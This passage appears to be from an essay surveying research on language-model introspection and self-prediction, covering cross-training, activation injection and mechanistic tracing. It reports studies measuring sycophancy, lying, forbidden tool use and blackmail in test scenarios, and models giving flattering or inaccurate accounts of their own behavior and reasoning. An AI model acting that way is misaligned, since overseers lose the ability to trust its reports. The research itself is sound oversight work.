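In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to explain its own behavior and cross-trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model of about the same size, to explain Qwen's. One task used multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" at the end. The models had to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. Qwen got both parts right 83.4 percent of the time, and Llama 58.1 percent. Without training, Qwen got both right 8.9 percent of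 the time.

In another task, the researchers replaced some of Qwen's internal activity with activity from a different prompt and asked both Qwen and Llama how Qwen's output would change. Qwen was right 64.0 percent of the time and Llama 54.1 percent.

The third task was to describe internal features, which are patterns of activity that tend to occur with a certain kind of text, such as names of cities. This time the target was Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers used several outside models, including two closely related to it. A language model scored the descriptions out of 100 by comparing them with reference descriptions.

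| Model describing Llama-3.1-8B's features | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |

The target did no better than its relatives, as Song and colleagues would have predicted. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that a model describes features well when its internal activity resembles the target's. In this task, the describing model receives a piece of the target's activity as input, so an unrelated model first has to learn how the target encodes information. The larger Llama scored only 63.9 unless the researchers first trained it to translate that activity. The target also learned faster than Qwen. With 0.8 percent of the training examples, it reached 71 percent of its final score, while Qwen reached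 35 percent.

The hint task involved no such code. Both models read ordinary text, so Qwen's 25-point lead needs another explanation. Llama may have been describing its own behavior instead of Qwen's. In a later experiment by several of the same researchers, the correct explanations for Qwen and for a version of Llama agreed on 53 percent of such questions. A Llama model that ignored its training and described itself perfectly could therefore have scored almost as well as the real one. If Llama did describe itself, it was a poor observer baseline, and an outsider that relied more on Qwen's records might have come much closer to Qwen's score.

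### Explanations that follow a change in behavior

That later experiment, by Guo and colleagues in *Introspective Coupling*, began with the practical problem that training a model to explain its behavior also changes the behavior, so the explanations it learns may soon be out of date. Suppose Qwen at first answers A with a hint and B without it. Its training examples teach it to say that removing the hint would change its answer to B. If it answers B either way by the end of training, it should now say that removing the hint would change nothing, but its training examples still contain the old explanation.

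Qwen usually got this right. When the old and new behavior called for different explanations and Qwen chose one of the two, it chose the one that fit the new behavior 79 percent of the time. The figure was 82 percent when it judged people's conduct in stories from Reddit, and 63 percent when it had to say whether it would refuse a request.

This worked only if the researchers also penalized changes in Qwen's ordinary answers during training. Without the penalty, Qwen's behavior changed much more, and its explanations fit the old behavior better than the new. In another version, the researchers made some of the training explanations wrong. Qwen's own explanations still followed its behavior when 70 percent of the training explanations were right, but became poor when only 60 percent were.

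The researchers also trained Qwen entirely on explanations of Llama's behavior. Qwen's explanations still matched its own behavior better than they matched Llama's, though their accuracy fell from 88 to 69 percent. This makes it more plausible that Llama was describing itself when Li and colleagues trained it to explain Qwen. The result is also puzzling, because the two models' explanations agreed on far fewer than 70 percent of questions. Perhaps another model's consistent habits disrupt training less than random errors do. Guo and colleagues acknowledge they don't fully understand when the effect occurs.

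They also ran something close to the near-twin test by training a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the behavior and explanations of the Qwen they had already trained. The copy explained the first model's behavior correctly 78.5 percent of the time, while the first model explained its own correctly about 88 percent of the time. Both started as the same model, so general differences between model families can't account for the gap. This is the best evidence here that a model can have information about its own behavior that even a very similar model lacks.

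This result is still compatible with self-simulation. The copy also explained its own behavior better than the behavior it had trained on, which we would expect if each model worked out its own answer and reported it. When Guo and colleagues altered Qwen's internal activity, changes that affected its answer tended to affect its explanation in the same direction (a correlation of .89), so the model seems to use much of the same computation for both.

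In a further test, Qwen was trained to answer multiple-choice questions written in gibberish, without any explanations of the answers. It explained its answers correctly 90.5 percent of the time, while a version that had never seen the gibberish performed at chance. An outside model that had also seen the gibberish answers might have done better, but the result shows that a model can explain new behavior without having seen explanations of it.

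### Edits to real prompts

Karvonen and colleagues ran the cross-training test on the odd behavior they had found in real conversations, such as Gemma's mistake about the random-number function. They used Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B, essentially the same pair as Li and colleagues. For each target, they trained both models on 23,944 examples of whether a given edit to a prompt would change the target's behavior.

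The target did not do better than the outsider in either case. All four trained models matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that read the same conversation but had no training on the targets. Training seems to have mostly taught the small models what a good reader could already work out.

In their main experiments, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on more examples and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own investigations of its behavior. They scored predictions by how often a model ranked a true claim about an edit above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Both Qwen models scored within 0.03 of Opus on every set of new claims. The large Qwen model, which had records of its own behavior, therefore did not clearly outperform Opus, an outside model without such records.

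Training on these varied cases did help with hints, which were not in the training data. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always said that a hint had changed its answer. After training, when the hint was a user's opinion about a moral dispute, Qwen was right about whether the hint had changed its answer 86.5 percent of the time, compared with 77.5 percent for Opus. On hints about exam questions, Qwen was right 65 percent of the time and Opus 82.5 percent. The comparison included no cross-trained model, so Qwen's lead on the moral disputes may only reflect what any model could have learned from Qwen's records.

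Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, reached a similar conclusion using nine kinds of question about a model's own behavior. Training improved scores in three model families, but tests across models did not consistently show that the improvement came from privileged access. Strong models also made simple mistakes about their own behavior. For example, a misleading sentence inserted into an arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, but the model predicted that the sentence would make no difference.

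*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports the opposite, concluding from its own tests that leading models do have privileged access to how they would behave. It also finds that this ability does not transfer easily from one task to another.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Model size doesn't seem to explain why the results differ. Li and colleagues found a large advantage in a model with 8 billion parameters, while Karvonen and colleagues found none in the same model. Li's result also suggests that self-prediction isn't limited to strong models, even though GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage in Binder's experiment.

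A better explanation is that models have an advantage when they can work out the relevant answer in a single pass, as they can with the second letter of a word or the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Most of the behavior that Karvonen and colleagues studied can't be worked out this way, because it appears over a long response and the right prediction depends on how often it occurs in many responses. Guo's results also fit this explanation, since Qwen's explanations followed its new behavior least reliably for refusals, which the researchers judged from whole responses, and more reliably in the two tasks with one-word or one-letter answers.

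Sampling temperature is an especially clear case because it changes how the program picks a word after the model has calculated the probabilities. Nothing in that calculation reveals the temperature, so the model can only infer it from text it has already written, which an outsider can also read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites an experiment in which models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models'.

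When a model can't work out its answer in advance, it often seems to rely on a theory of what is usual. Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely it was to use any of a list of built-in functions in a short program. It estimated 92 percent, reasoning that one of them, "max", was the standard choice for such a problem. It used a listed function in one of five attempts. Any programmer could reasonably have made the same wrong guess.

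Binder's negative result on hints fits this explanation less well. A short answer should be easy to simulate whether or not there is a hint, and Li and colleagues found a large advantage on a similar task. Perhaps comparing two simulated answers is harder than simulating one, and Binder's models had too little practice at it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such advantages may be fragile. They also suggest that their own varied task may need more training data, because a model has to learn how the target generally behaves before it can learn to use any private information.

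These explanations could be tested against each other with the same pair of models. An experimenter could sort real prompts by whether the behavior shows in the first word of the response or only later, and train the target, a near-twin and an unrelated model on equal numbers of each. If the target has an advantage only when the behavior shows in the first word, however much training data it gets, it is probably simulating its answers. If the advantage also appears for later behavior once there is enough data, Karvonen and colleagues were right that their models needed more training.

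## Whether a model's self-description fits that model in particular

The cross-training test requires a second model and many records of the target's behavior. A simpler control changes only the question. An experimenter asks a model how often it would do something, and then how often "capable AI agents in general" would do it. If the second answer predicts the model's behavior as well as the first, the model has shown no knowledge of itself beyond what it believes about AI systems. Nisbett and Wilson similarly wanted to compare the weights the stockbroker claims for herself with those she would attribute to another broker.

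In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used these generic-subject questions to test whether a model's description of its own behavior is about that model in particular.

### Giving in to a user who is wrong

One of their tests concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each model answered 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 academic subjects. Whenever the model answered correctly, a scripted user insisted that a different option was right. A model's sycophancy rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers that it then abandoned.

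Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama 3.3 70B how often it would give in for each subject, and it answered 0 percent every time. They scored this as a correlation of zero because identical answers don't indicate where the model is more likely to give in. For the subject they use as an example, Llama also answered 0 percent when asked about a capable AI assistant instead of itself.

Next they showed Llama the exact questions and the user's objections, and asked how likely it was to give in on each. Its predictions, averaged by subject, correlated .20 with its measured rates of giving in. The average rates for other models, which can be calculated without asking Llama anything, correlated .37 with Llama's measured rates. Some subjects evidently make many models give in, and Llama's predictions captured less of this pattern than the other models' behavior did.

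### Nine kinds of behavior

One of the other evaluations measures whether a model's decisions about loans, jobs or parole depend on a person's age, sex or race. Another counts correct exam answers, and a third counts how often a model picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points. Others test whether a model lies or uses a forbidden tool under pressure. In two, the model plays an airline agent whose customer demands something the airline's policy forbids, with one counting broken rules and the other counting customers passed on to a human. The last puts the model in invented scenarios where it can blackmail someone, leak documents or let someone die.

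Blandfort and Pawar tested six small or medium-sized models, along with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each of these three larger models with and without reasoning, which makes twelve entries in all. They compared fifteen ways of predicting the rates, choosing the settings on one part of the data and scoring the predictions on the rest. The main results, averaged over models and evaluations, were these:

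| Information available | Who answers, and about whom | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | .04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | .16 |
| The model's record in other situations | The model, about itself | .19 |
| The model's record in other situations | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | .28 |
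| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | .24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | .28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves (average) | .35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | Nobody (average rate) | .53 |

Models predicted themselves better when they had more information, but asking about the model itself gave no advantage over asking a generic question. When the models could see the exact questions, the difference between .24 and .28 was small enough to be chance.

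Claude Sonnet 4 predicted a model's behavior from its record better than the model itself did, but this may be because Sonnet 4 is better at interpreting records in general. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read every model's record, including its own. When a model read its own record, its predictions correlated .24 with behavior, compared with .25 when it read another model's, so knowing that a record was its own didn't help a model interpret it.

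The .35 for other models' answers overstates how well any single outsider would do, because averaging several answers cancels some of their individual errors. A group can therefore beat the target even if none of its members would. The .53 is a different kind of baseline because it requires running the whole test on other models. A developer who wants to predict behavior in a situation too expensive to test may not be able to do that.

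### How much there was to know

A low correlation might mean only that the measured rates were unreliable. Suppose a model gets 15 of the 20 questions in a subject right, and its true tendency is to give in 20 percent of the time. With only 15 questions to measure it on, the measured rate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points (√(0.2 × 0.8 / 15) = 0.10), so even someone who knew the true tendency couldn't predict the measured rate exactly.

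Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach. They repeatedly simulated two runs of the same test from the measured rates and calculated how closely the paired results correlated. The ceiling is the square root of that correlation. If the simulated results correlate .64, for example, the ceiling is .80, and a prediction that correlates .40 with behavior reaches half the ceiling. They left out combinations of model and evaluation with a ceiling below about .71. In the typical remaining case, predictions by a model that had seen the exact questions reached 27 percent of the ceiling.

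Nor can a model show self-knowledge if it behaves just like every other model. To estimate how much of a model's behavior was its own, Blandfort and Pawar calculated

self-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is .60 and c is .80, other models' behavior accounts for 56 percent of the reliable variation, which leaves 44 percent for the model to know about itself. This is an upper limit, because some of the remainder may follow no pattern that anyone could describe. It also depends on which other models are in the comparison.

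The share was only about .04 for exam scores, because models find the same subjects hard. Failing to show self-knowledge there means very little. The share was about .97 for breaking the airline's rules, but each correlation in that evaluation rests on just seven situations, and the models saw only the opening of what could become a long conversation.

The decisions about loans and jobs make a better test. The share was .76, each correlation rests on 33 comparisons, and the models could read everything that defined each case. The models' predictions about themselves and their predictions about AI agents in general both correlated .26 with their behavior.

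### Whose behavior the answers fit

The generic-subject control has a problem, because a model might answer a question about AI agents in general by working out what it would do itself. People may do the same when they want to know how others react to losing a credit card and imagine losing their own. The model's answers about agents in general and about itself would then both contain information about the model, and they could be equally accurate for that reason.

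In a preliminary test, Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how another model, identified by name, would score on exam questions. The predictions correlated .21 with the named model's scores and .28 with the predicting model's own scores, a sign that models may draw on their own performance when predicting another's. Removing the word "you" from the instructions can't prevent this, because a model may start to answer an exam question as it reads it, whichever model it is asked about.

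They therefore also compared each model's answers about itself with every model's behavior. If a model works out its own response, its answers should fit its own behavior best, however the experimenter phrases the question. The answers correlated .27 with the model's own behavior and .25 with other models' behavior, a difference of .02. In the data used to choose the settings, two evaluations had shown much larger differences, .21 for using forbidden tools and .17 for exam scores. In the final data, these fell to −.11 and .03.

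One result is compatible with a little self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar statistically removed whatever the other models' average behavior could predict, models' answers about the exact questions still had a correlation of .12 with their own behavior. But a model could achieve this by noticing something in the questions that the average doesn't reflect, as a careful outsider might.

### What changes when the question says "you"

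Asking a model about itself changed its answers, but the main consistent effect was on how high its predicted rates were. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they could see the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. They predicted higher exam scores for themselves, so they weren't simply giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them. By contrast, people in Latané and Darley's experiments on helping denied that other witnesses would influence anyone, themselves included.

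Some of the lower rates that models give for themselves may be statements of intent rather than flattering predictions. A model asked whether it would lie often states a policy ("I would not") and gives a rate of exactly 0, but it is more likely to estimate a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. In one test of the smaller models, 72 percent of the models' answers about themselves were exactly 0, compared with 49 percent of their answers about AI agents in general.

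Models may also know their tendencies and decline to admit them. Blandfort and Pawar tried to avoid this problem on four evaluations by asking a model only how many behaviors on a list it would engage in. They compared its counts for lists with and without the sensitive behavior, so the model never had to admit to any particular one. The resulting estimates did not correlate with behavior. This makes concealment less likely to be the main explanation, though Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish it from ignorance.

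They conclude that developers shouldn't take a model's "I would not" as reassurance, and that asking about AI agents in general is better when they can't measure the behavior. However, the generic question makes errors more balanced, not smaller. When models saw the exact questions, their predictions were off by an average of 23 percentage points for themselves and 24 for AI agents in general. The personal question was much more accurate in one case, where models saw only a description of the behavior. They underestimated how often they themselves would choose wrong answers to earn points by 2 percentage points on average, while their answers about AI agents in general were 31 percentage points too high.

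### Larger models and further training

Larger models' self-reports weren't clearly more accurate. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was only .02 higher for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro than for the smaller models. The margin of error runs from −.12 to +.17, so a modest improvement is possible. Across the twelve entries, higher exam scores tended to go with more accurate self-reports (a correlation of .48), but with so few entries this could be chance. Developers have since released stronger models.

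One possible remedy is to train a model on a record of its own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, teaching each to look at a few example questions and predict how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer "yes" to. But as with training on explanations, the record may soon be out of date, because the training changes the same weights that produce the model's behavior.

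Blandfort and Pawar tested how well Qwen2.5-72B predicted its bias toward "yes," meaning how much more often it endorsed a behavior when "yes" was the endorsing answer than when "no" was. After training, its predictions correlated more strongly with its old behavior (.95) than with its new behavior (.85). Llama's behavior changed most, and its predictions fit its new behavior (.93) better than its old behavior (.74), although Blandfort and Pawar say that it partly describes the model it used to be. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern for explanations. In either case, an experimenter has to measure the behavior again after training to know whether the description is right.

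Blandfort and Pawar also used up to four of the nine evaluations to compare the models before and after the training, and found no broad effect. The models improved at some predictions close to what they had practiced, but these gains seldom carried over to other kinds of behavior.

### How often and why

Blandfort and Pawar also trained models, as Binder and colleagues had, to predict some property of their next answer, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent. But the correlation between its self-reports of how often it would behave in various ways and its actual behavior barely rose, from .18 to .19. The same thing happened with three other model families.

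They suggest that a model can work out its next answer while reading the prompt, but that how often it gives in to users is a fact about many conversations and need not appear in its calculations during any one of them. They didn't look inside the models to check this, but it would explain why a model can learn to predict a single answer without learning how it tends to behave.

Knowing the reason for one answer is also different from knowing how often the model behaves a certain way. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanation of one answer helps others predict its answer to a similar case, and helps slightly more than another model's explanation does. But a model might correctly explain that it expects an employee to leave because she is new, without knowing how often it would abandon that prediction if a user objected. Similarly, a person can know which remark spoiled her morning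 without knowing how strongly sleep affects her mood over two months.

The two results are closer than they first appear. In the swap test, explanations from other model families supplied about nine tenths of the benefit. Blandfort and Pawar likewise found that models' answers about themselves fit other models almost as well as they fit the models that gave them. Both experiments suggest that most of what a model says about itself would be true of many models, though a small part may be specific to it.

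The distinction between reasons and rates doesn't explain every failure, because when models saw the exact questions, they considered them one at a time, and the experimenters averaged the answers afterwards. But the models still had to predict what they would do after an objection, not explain an answer they had already given. An experimenter could combine the two tests by asking a model that has just given in to an objection why it did so. A predictor would then use either that explanation or the model's account of why AI systems in general give in to predict whether the model will give in on the next question.

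### Reading one's own temperature

A model that could look up its past behavior might describe itself accurately without special access to its own workings. Researchers disagree about whether this inference should count as introspection. The dispute began with sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its own temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called the sentence simple and factual, and concluded that its temperature was low. At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and concluded that its temperature was high.

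Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. In their example, the sampling temperature affected the style of the model's sentence, and the model inferred the temperature from that style. They add that a model could do the same reasoning in a hidden chain of thought, much as people talk to themselves when they reflect. They chose this definition partly because it fits theories such as Carruthers', which hold that people understand themselves in the same way they understand others.

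The definition still excludes much of what models say about themselves. When a newer Gemini model described how it had written a poem, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. Comșa and Shanahan concluded that the model was imitating human writers and that most of its report had no suitable causal link to its internal states. They used the temperature example to clarify a concept and did not claim that models could usually judge their temperature correctly.

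Song, Mahowald, Hu and Harvey Lederman replied in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes up. If she then reports that she has a fever, her report is correct and was caused by the fever, but nobody would say that she introspected. They propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. An outsider can read the sentence about elephants as easily as the model can, so inferring the model's sampling temperature from that sentence doesn't qualify.

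The researchers also tested four newer models from OpenAI and Google, asking for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low temperature after writing a factual one, whatever the real setting was. When other models were given the sentences and the original requests, they judged the temperature just as well as the model that wrote the sentences, but neither did better than chance.

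The first result is a problem even for the looser definition, because the reports depended mostly on what kind of sentence the researchers requested. The second is weaker evidence about whether models have privileged access to anything else, because nothing in a model's calculations reveals its temperature. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the models that wrote the sentences, because they judged them at the temperature being tested, up to the maximum of 2, while the outside models answered at temperature 0.

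Taken literally, the stricter definition might exclude Binder's result too, even though the paper cites Binder's experiments as evidence of privileged access. An outsider who wants the second letter of a model's answer can give the model the task and read the letter, which takes about as much computation as asking the model to predict it.

The looser definition is enough for a user who only wants an accurate report, however the model arrived at it. But it would also cover the man in Bem's example who infers from his eating habits that he likes brown bread, so it can't separate introspection from self-interpretation. A developer deciding whether to ask the model or an outside observer needs the stricter definition, because it makes the observer's accuracy part of the test.

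Later work has mostly taken the stricter view. *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, excludes any report that the model could have inferred from its own earlier output. For example, a model might notice that its last few replies look strange and realize that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules. That is useful, but anyone reading the conversation could have realized the same thing.

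## What happens inside a model when it explains itself

Guo and colleagues found that a model explained its own behavior better than a near-copy did, but their result could not show how. The model might have silently computed its answer, recalled a stored fact about itself, or kept track of its own processing. Any of these could produce the same score, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

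A language model passes each piece of text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Researchers can record these numbers to find out how the model reached an answer, then compare that process with its explanation. With a model, but not with Ana, they can also change some of the numbers, leave the text alone, and see whether the report changes.

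### Accurate reports that don't depend on their subject

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report on their own activations, such as how strongly one artificial neuron responded to a particular word. On new text, the reports correlated closely with the real values. When the researchers overwrote the neuron's value while the model was reading, some reports about early layers followed the new value, but reports about late layers mostly did no better than chance.

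The models had learned to infer the value from something else. If a neuron responds strongly to words for food, a model can correctly report a high value for "bread" from the word alone, without using the neuron. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. When they included overwritten values in the training, the models' reports began to follow those values and also became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. A model can therefore learn to read some of its own activations, but training it to give correct reports doesn't ensure that it will.

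### Carrying the one

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the clearest case of an explanation that doesn't match the process. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two paths working in parallel. One path estimates the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get about 92. The other works out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get the correct answer, 95, which is the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

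When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but it isn't the one the researchers had traced. They traced the answer again in this conversation and found the same two paths, so the model had not switched methods.

Other evidence indicates that the last-digit path affects what the model writes. The component for "6 plus 9" is also active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and it helps the model predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the component for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

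Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such a guide. If so, it explained itself as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do, by applying a causal theory of how people typically reason. Someone who knew nothing about Claude could have given the same explanation, since almost any adult would say that you add 36 and 59 by carrying the one.

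One case is enough to show that a model can answer correctly and give a sensible explanation without describing what it did, but not how often models' explanations are wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the model could have done some carrying that the method missed. The model may also have taken the question as a request to justify the answer, as a teacher would, rather than describe its own steps.

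Other models may add differently. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that simple classifiers could read the carries from the activations of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct as it added, although this alone doesn't prove the model used them. Claude's written steps are sometimes accurate. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, its activations included the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. But when it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, the researchers found no evidence of any calculation.

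### Inserting a concept

Lindsey changed models' activations and asked the models whether they noticed. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added this pattern to the activations at one layer:

new activations = old activations + strength × concept pattern

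In the prompt, researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. To succeed, the model had to answer coherently that it detected a thought and name the right concept. It also had to report the thought before using the word for the concept, because an injected concept makes a model likely to talk about that concept, and the model could then infer the injection from its own words.

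Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best injection strength, when the concept was injected about two thirds of the way through its layers. Without an injection, neither it nor the other released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. The prompt was the same with or without an injection, so an outside model reading it could only have guessed whether there was one. To check whether injections simply make a model say yes, Lindsey also injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say yes more often.

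Opus 4.1 still failed on most trials. In one response with "ocean" injected, it denied any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. Nisbett and Wilson's students likewise named Tide without mentioning the word pairs they had memorized. When the model succeeded, it often described how the thought felt, but Lindsey warns that it may have made up these details.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it was

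Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. When the concept was injected at the best layer, Qwen detected the injection in 53.9 percent of its usable responses and Llama in 31.7 percent. But neither model named the right concept more than 14 percent of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8 percent of the time.

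The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partly recognized the injected concept, these guesses should have resembled it instead. Qwen's correct guesses came 15 to 43 words into its responses, and its wrong ones about 12 words in. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it nearly as often, but with injections at later layers it mentioned the concept much less. This suggests that the injected pattern produced many of the correct guesses by pushing the model to talk about the concept.

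Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model can detect that something is unusual but not identify it. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which a real signal is followed by a made-up story about its content. The comparison fits Qwen's guesses well. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97 percent when told only "Name a word", so it can guess "apple" without any information about the injection.

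Their controls also make the detection look less specific. At one of the settings where detection was most convincing, Qwen said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than that, so a readiness to report strange experiences can't explain the whole effect. But at many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself.

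Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found a similar separation in Gemma 3 27B between detecting an injected concept and naming it. Some components just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later components that otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept depends on largely different components. When the researchers removed the internal pattern behind the model's refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent, so the model may detect more than it normally reports.

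"Content-agnostic" may be too strong, though. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected one of nine concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model usually denied the injection, but with a suitable prompt they recovered 1.05 bits of information about which concept they had injected. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts every time would take 3.17 bits (log₂ 9). Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can make a concept more likely to come up without the model recognizing it as injected.

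Not every model can report such changes. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, and none could tell altered runs from unaltered ones better than chance. Yet for two of these models, a simple classifier given the same activations was right 75 percent of the time for one and 96 percent for the other, so the activations contained information that the models did not report.

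When models do report a change, the task may be easier than it looks. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations for one of nine sentences and asked it which one. OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6 percent of the time. Early in the model's training, when the model itself was still guessing, a simple classifier could already find the sentence 98.3 percent of the time. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2 percent of the time, against 11.1 percent by chance. The alteration is easy to detect, and a model could learn to report it without learning to examine its own reasoning.

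### Representing one's own state

*Can LLMs Introspect?* sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense, privileged access and second-order computation. Second-order computation requires a model's report to come from a representation about another of the model's representations, such as "my answer was a guess". A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size would be reliable and would depend on the model's internal state. It would still fail this second condition, because it would respond to the activations without representing anything about them.

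The researchers tested Lindsey's result by adding trials in which they did not inject a concept but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with one. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the original test, often reported injected thoughts here too. When the researchers offered separate answers for an altered prompt and altered activations, neither model could reliably tell the two apart. The researchers conclude that the models may have detected only that something was unusual.

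It also finds that Binder's and Plunkett's results satisfy the first condition but leave the second open, since silent computation or stored facts could explain them. A result from Li Ji-An and colleagues failed even the first condition. They had found that models could learn from examples to predict labels calculated from their own activations, but the new experiments showed that simple classifiers could predict such labels just as well from the input words alone.

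By contrast, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, count anomaly detection as introspective access if the report depends on the internal change and doesn't merely put the injected concept into words. They injected concepts at one of ten positions in a prompt and found one small group of components that affects whether a model reports a change, and another that affects which position it names. When they redirected the second group's attention to a different position, the models most often named that position. This identifies part of the process that produces the report, which can't be identified from a score.

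The trials with the "obsessed" models are good evidence that the reports don't specifically track injections. They are weaker evidence that the models don't monitor themselves, because the prompt may have put the models in an unusual state, and the paper acknowledges that a real monitor might detect a state without identifying its source. Similarly, Zanna and Cooper's students apparently felt tense without knowing whether an essay or a pill had caused it.

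The second condition may also be stricter than a user needs. Someone who wants to know why a model rejected a loan application needs a report that depends on the real cause. It matters less whether the model represented that cause as a state of its own.

### Whether choosing and reporting share computation

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) asked whether a model uses the same parts of its network to make choices and to describe how it makes them. They trained Qwen3-32B on the choices of 100 invented characters with random preferences, as in Plunkett's earlier work, but never trained it to report those preferences.

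The model learned to make the intended choices before it could describe them accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind its choices correlated .82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated only .25 with the weights it was using. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were .92 and .83. Between those two points, the information about preferences shifted five or six layers earlier in the network.

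Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the parts of the model that put preferences into words can use only information stored in early enough layers. Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, normally learned the choices but could not report on them. When the researchers restricted its training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate. Restricting training to later layers did not have this effect.

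They then made 32 pairs of small add-on networks, called adapters, and trained both members of each pair on the choices of the same new character. They attached one to the 1,000-step model, which then reported inaccurately, and the other to the 3,000-step model, which reported accurately. Both versions chose well. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing (a list of numbers, a) and to reporting (a second list, b), and compared the lists:

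similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose an adapter has three parts, which contribute 8, 2 and 0 to choosing. If they contribute 6, 3 and 1 to reporting, the similarity between the two sets of contributions is .97. If they instead contribute 0, 2 and 8 to reporting, it is .06. In the experiment, the similarity averaged .34 for the accurate reporters and .08 for the inaccurate ones. The accurate reporters relied most on layer 38 for both tasks, while the inaccurate ones relied most on layer 38 for reporting and layer 49 for choosing.

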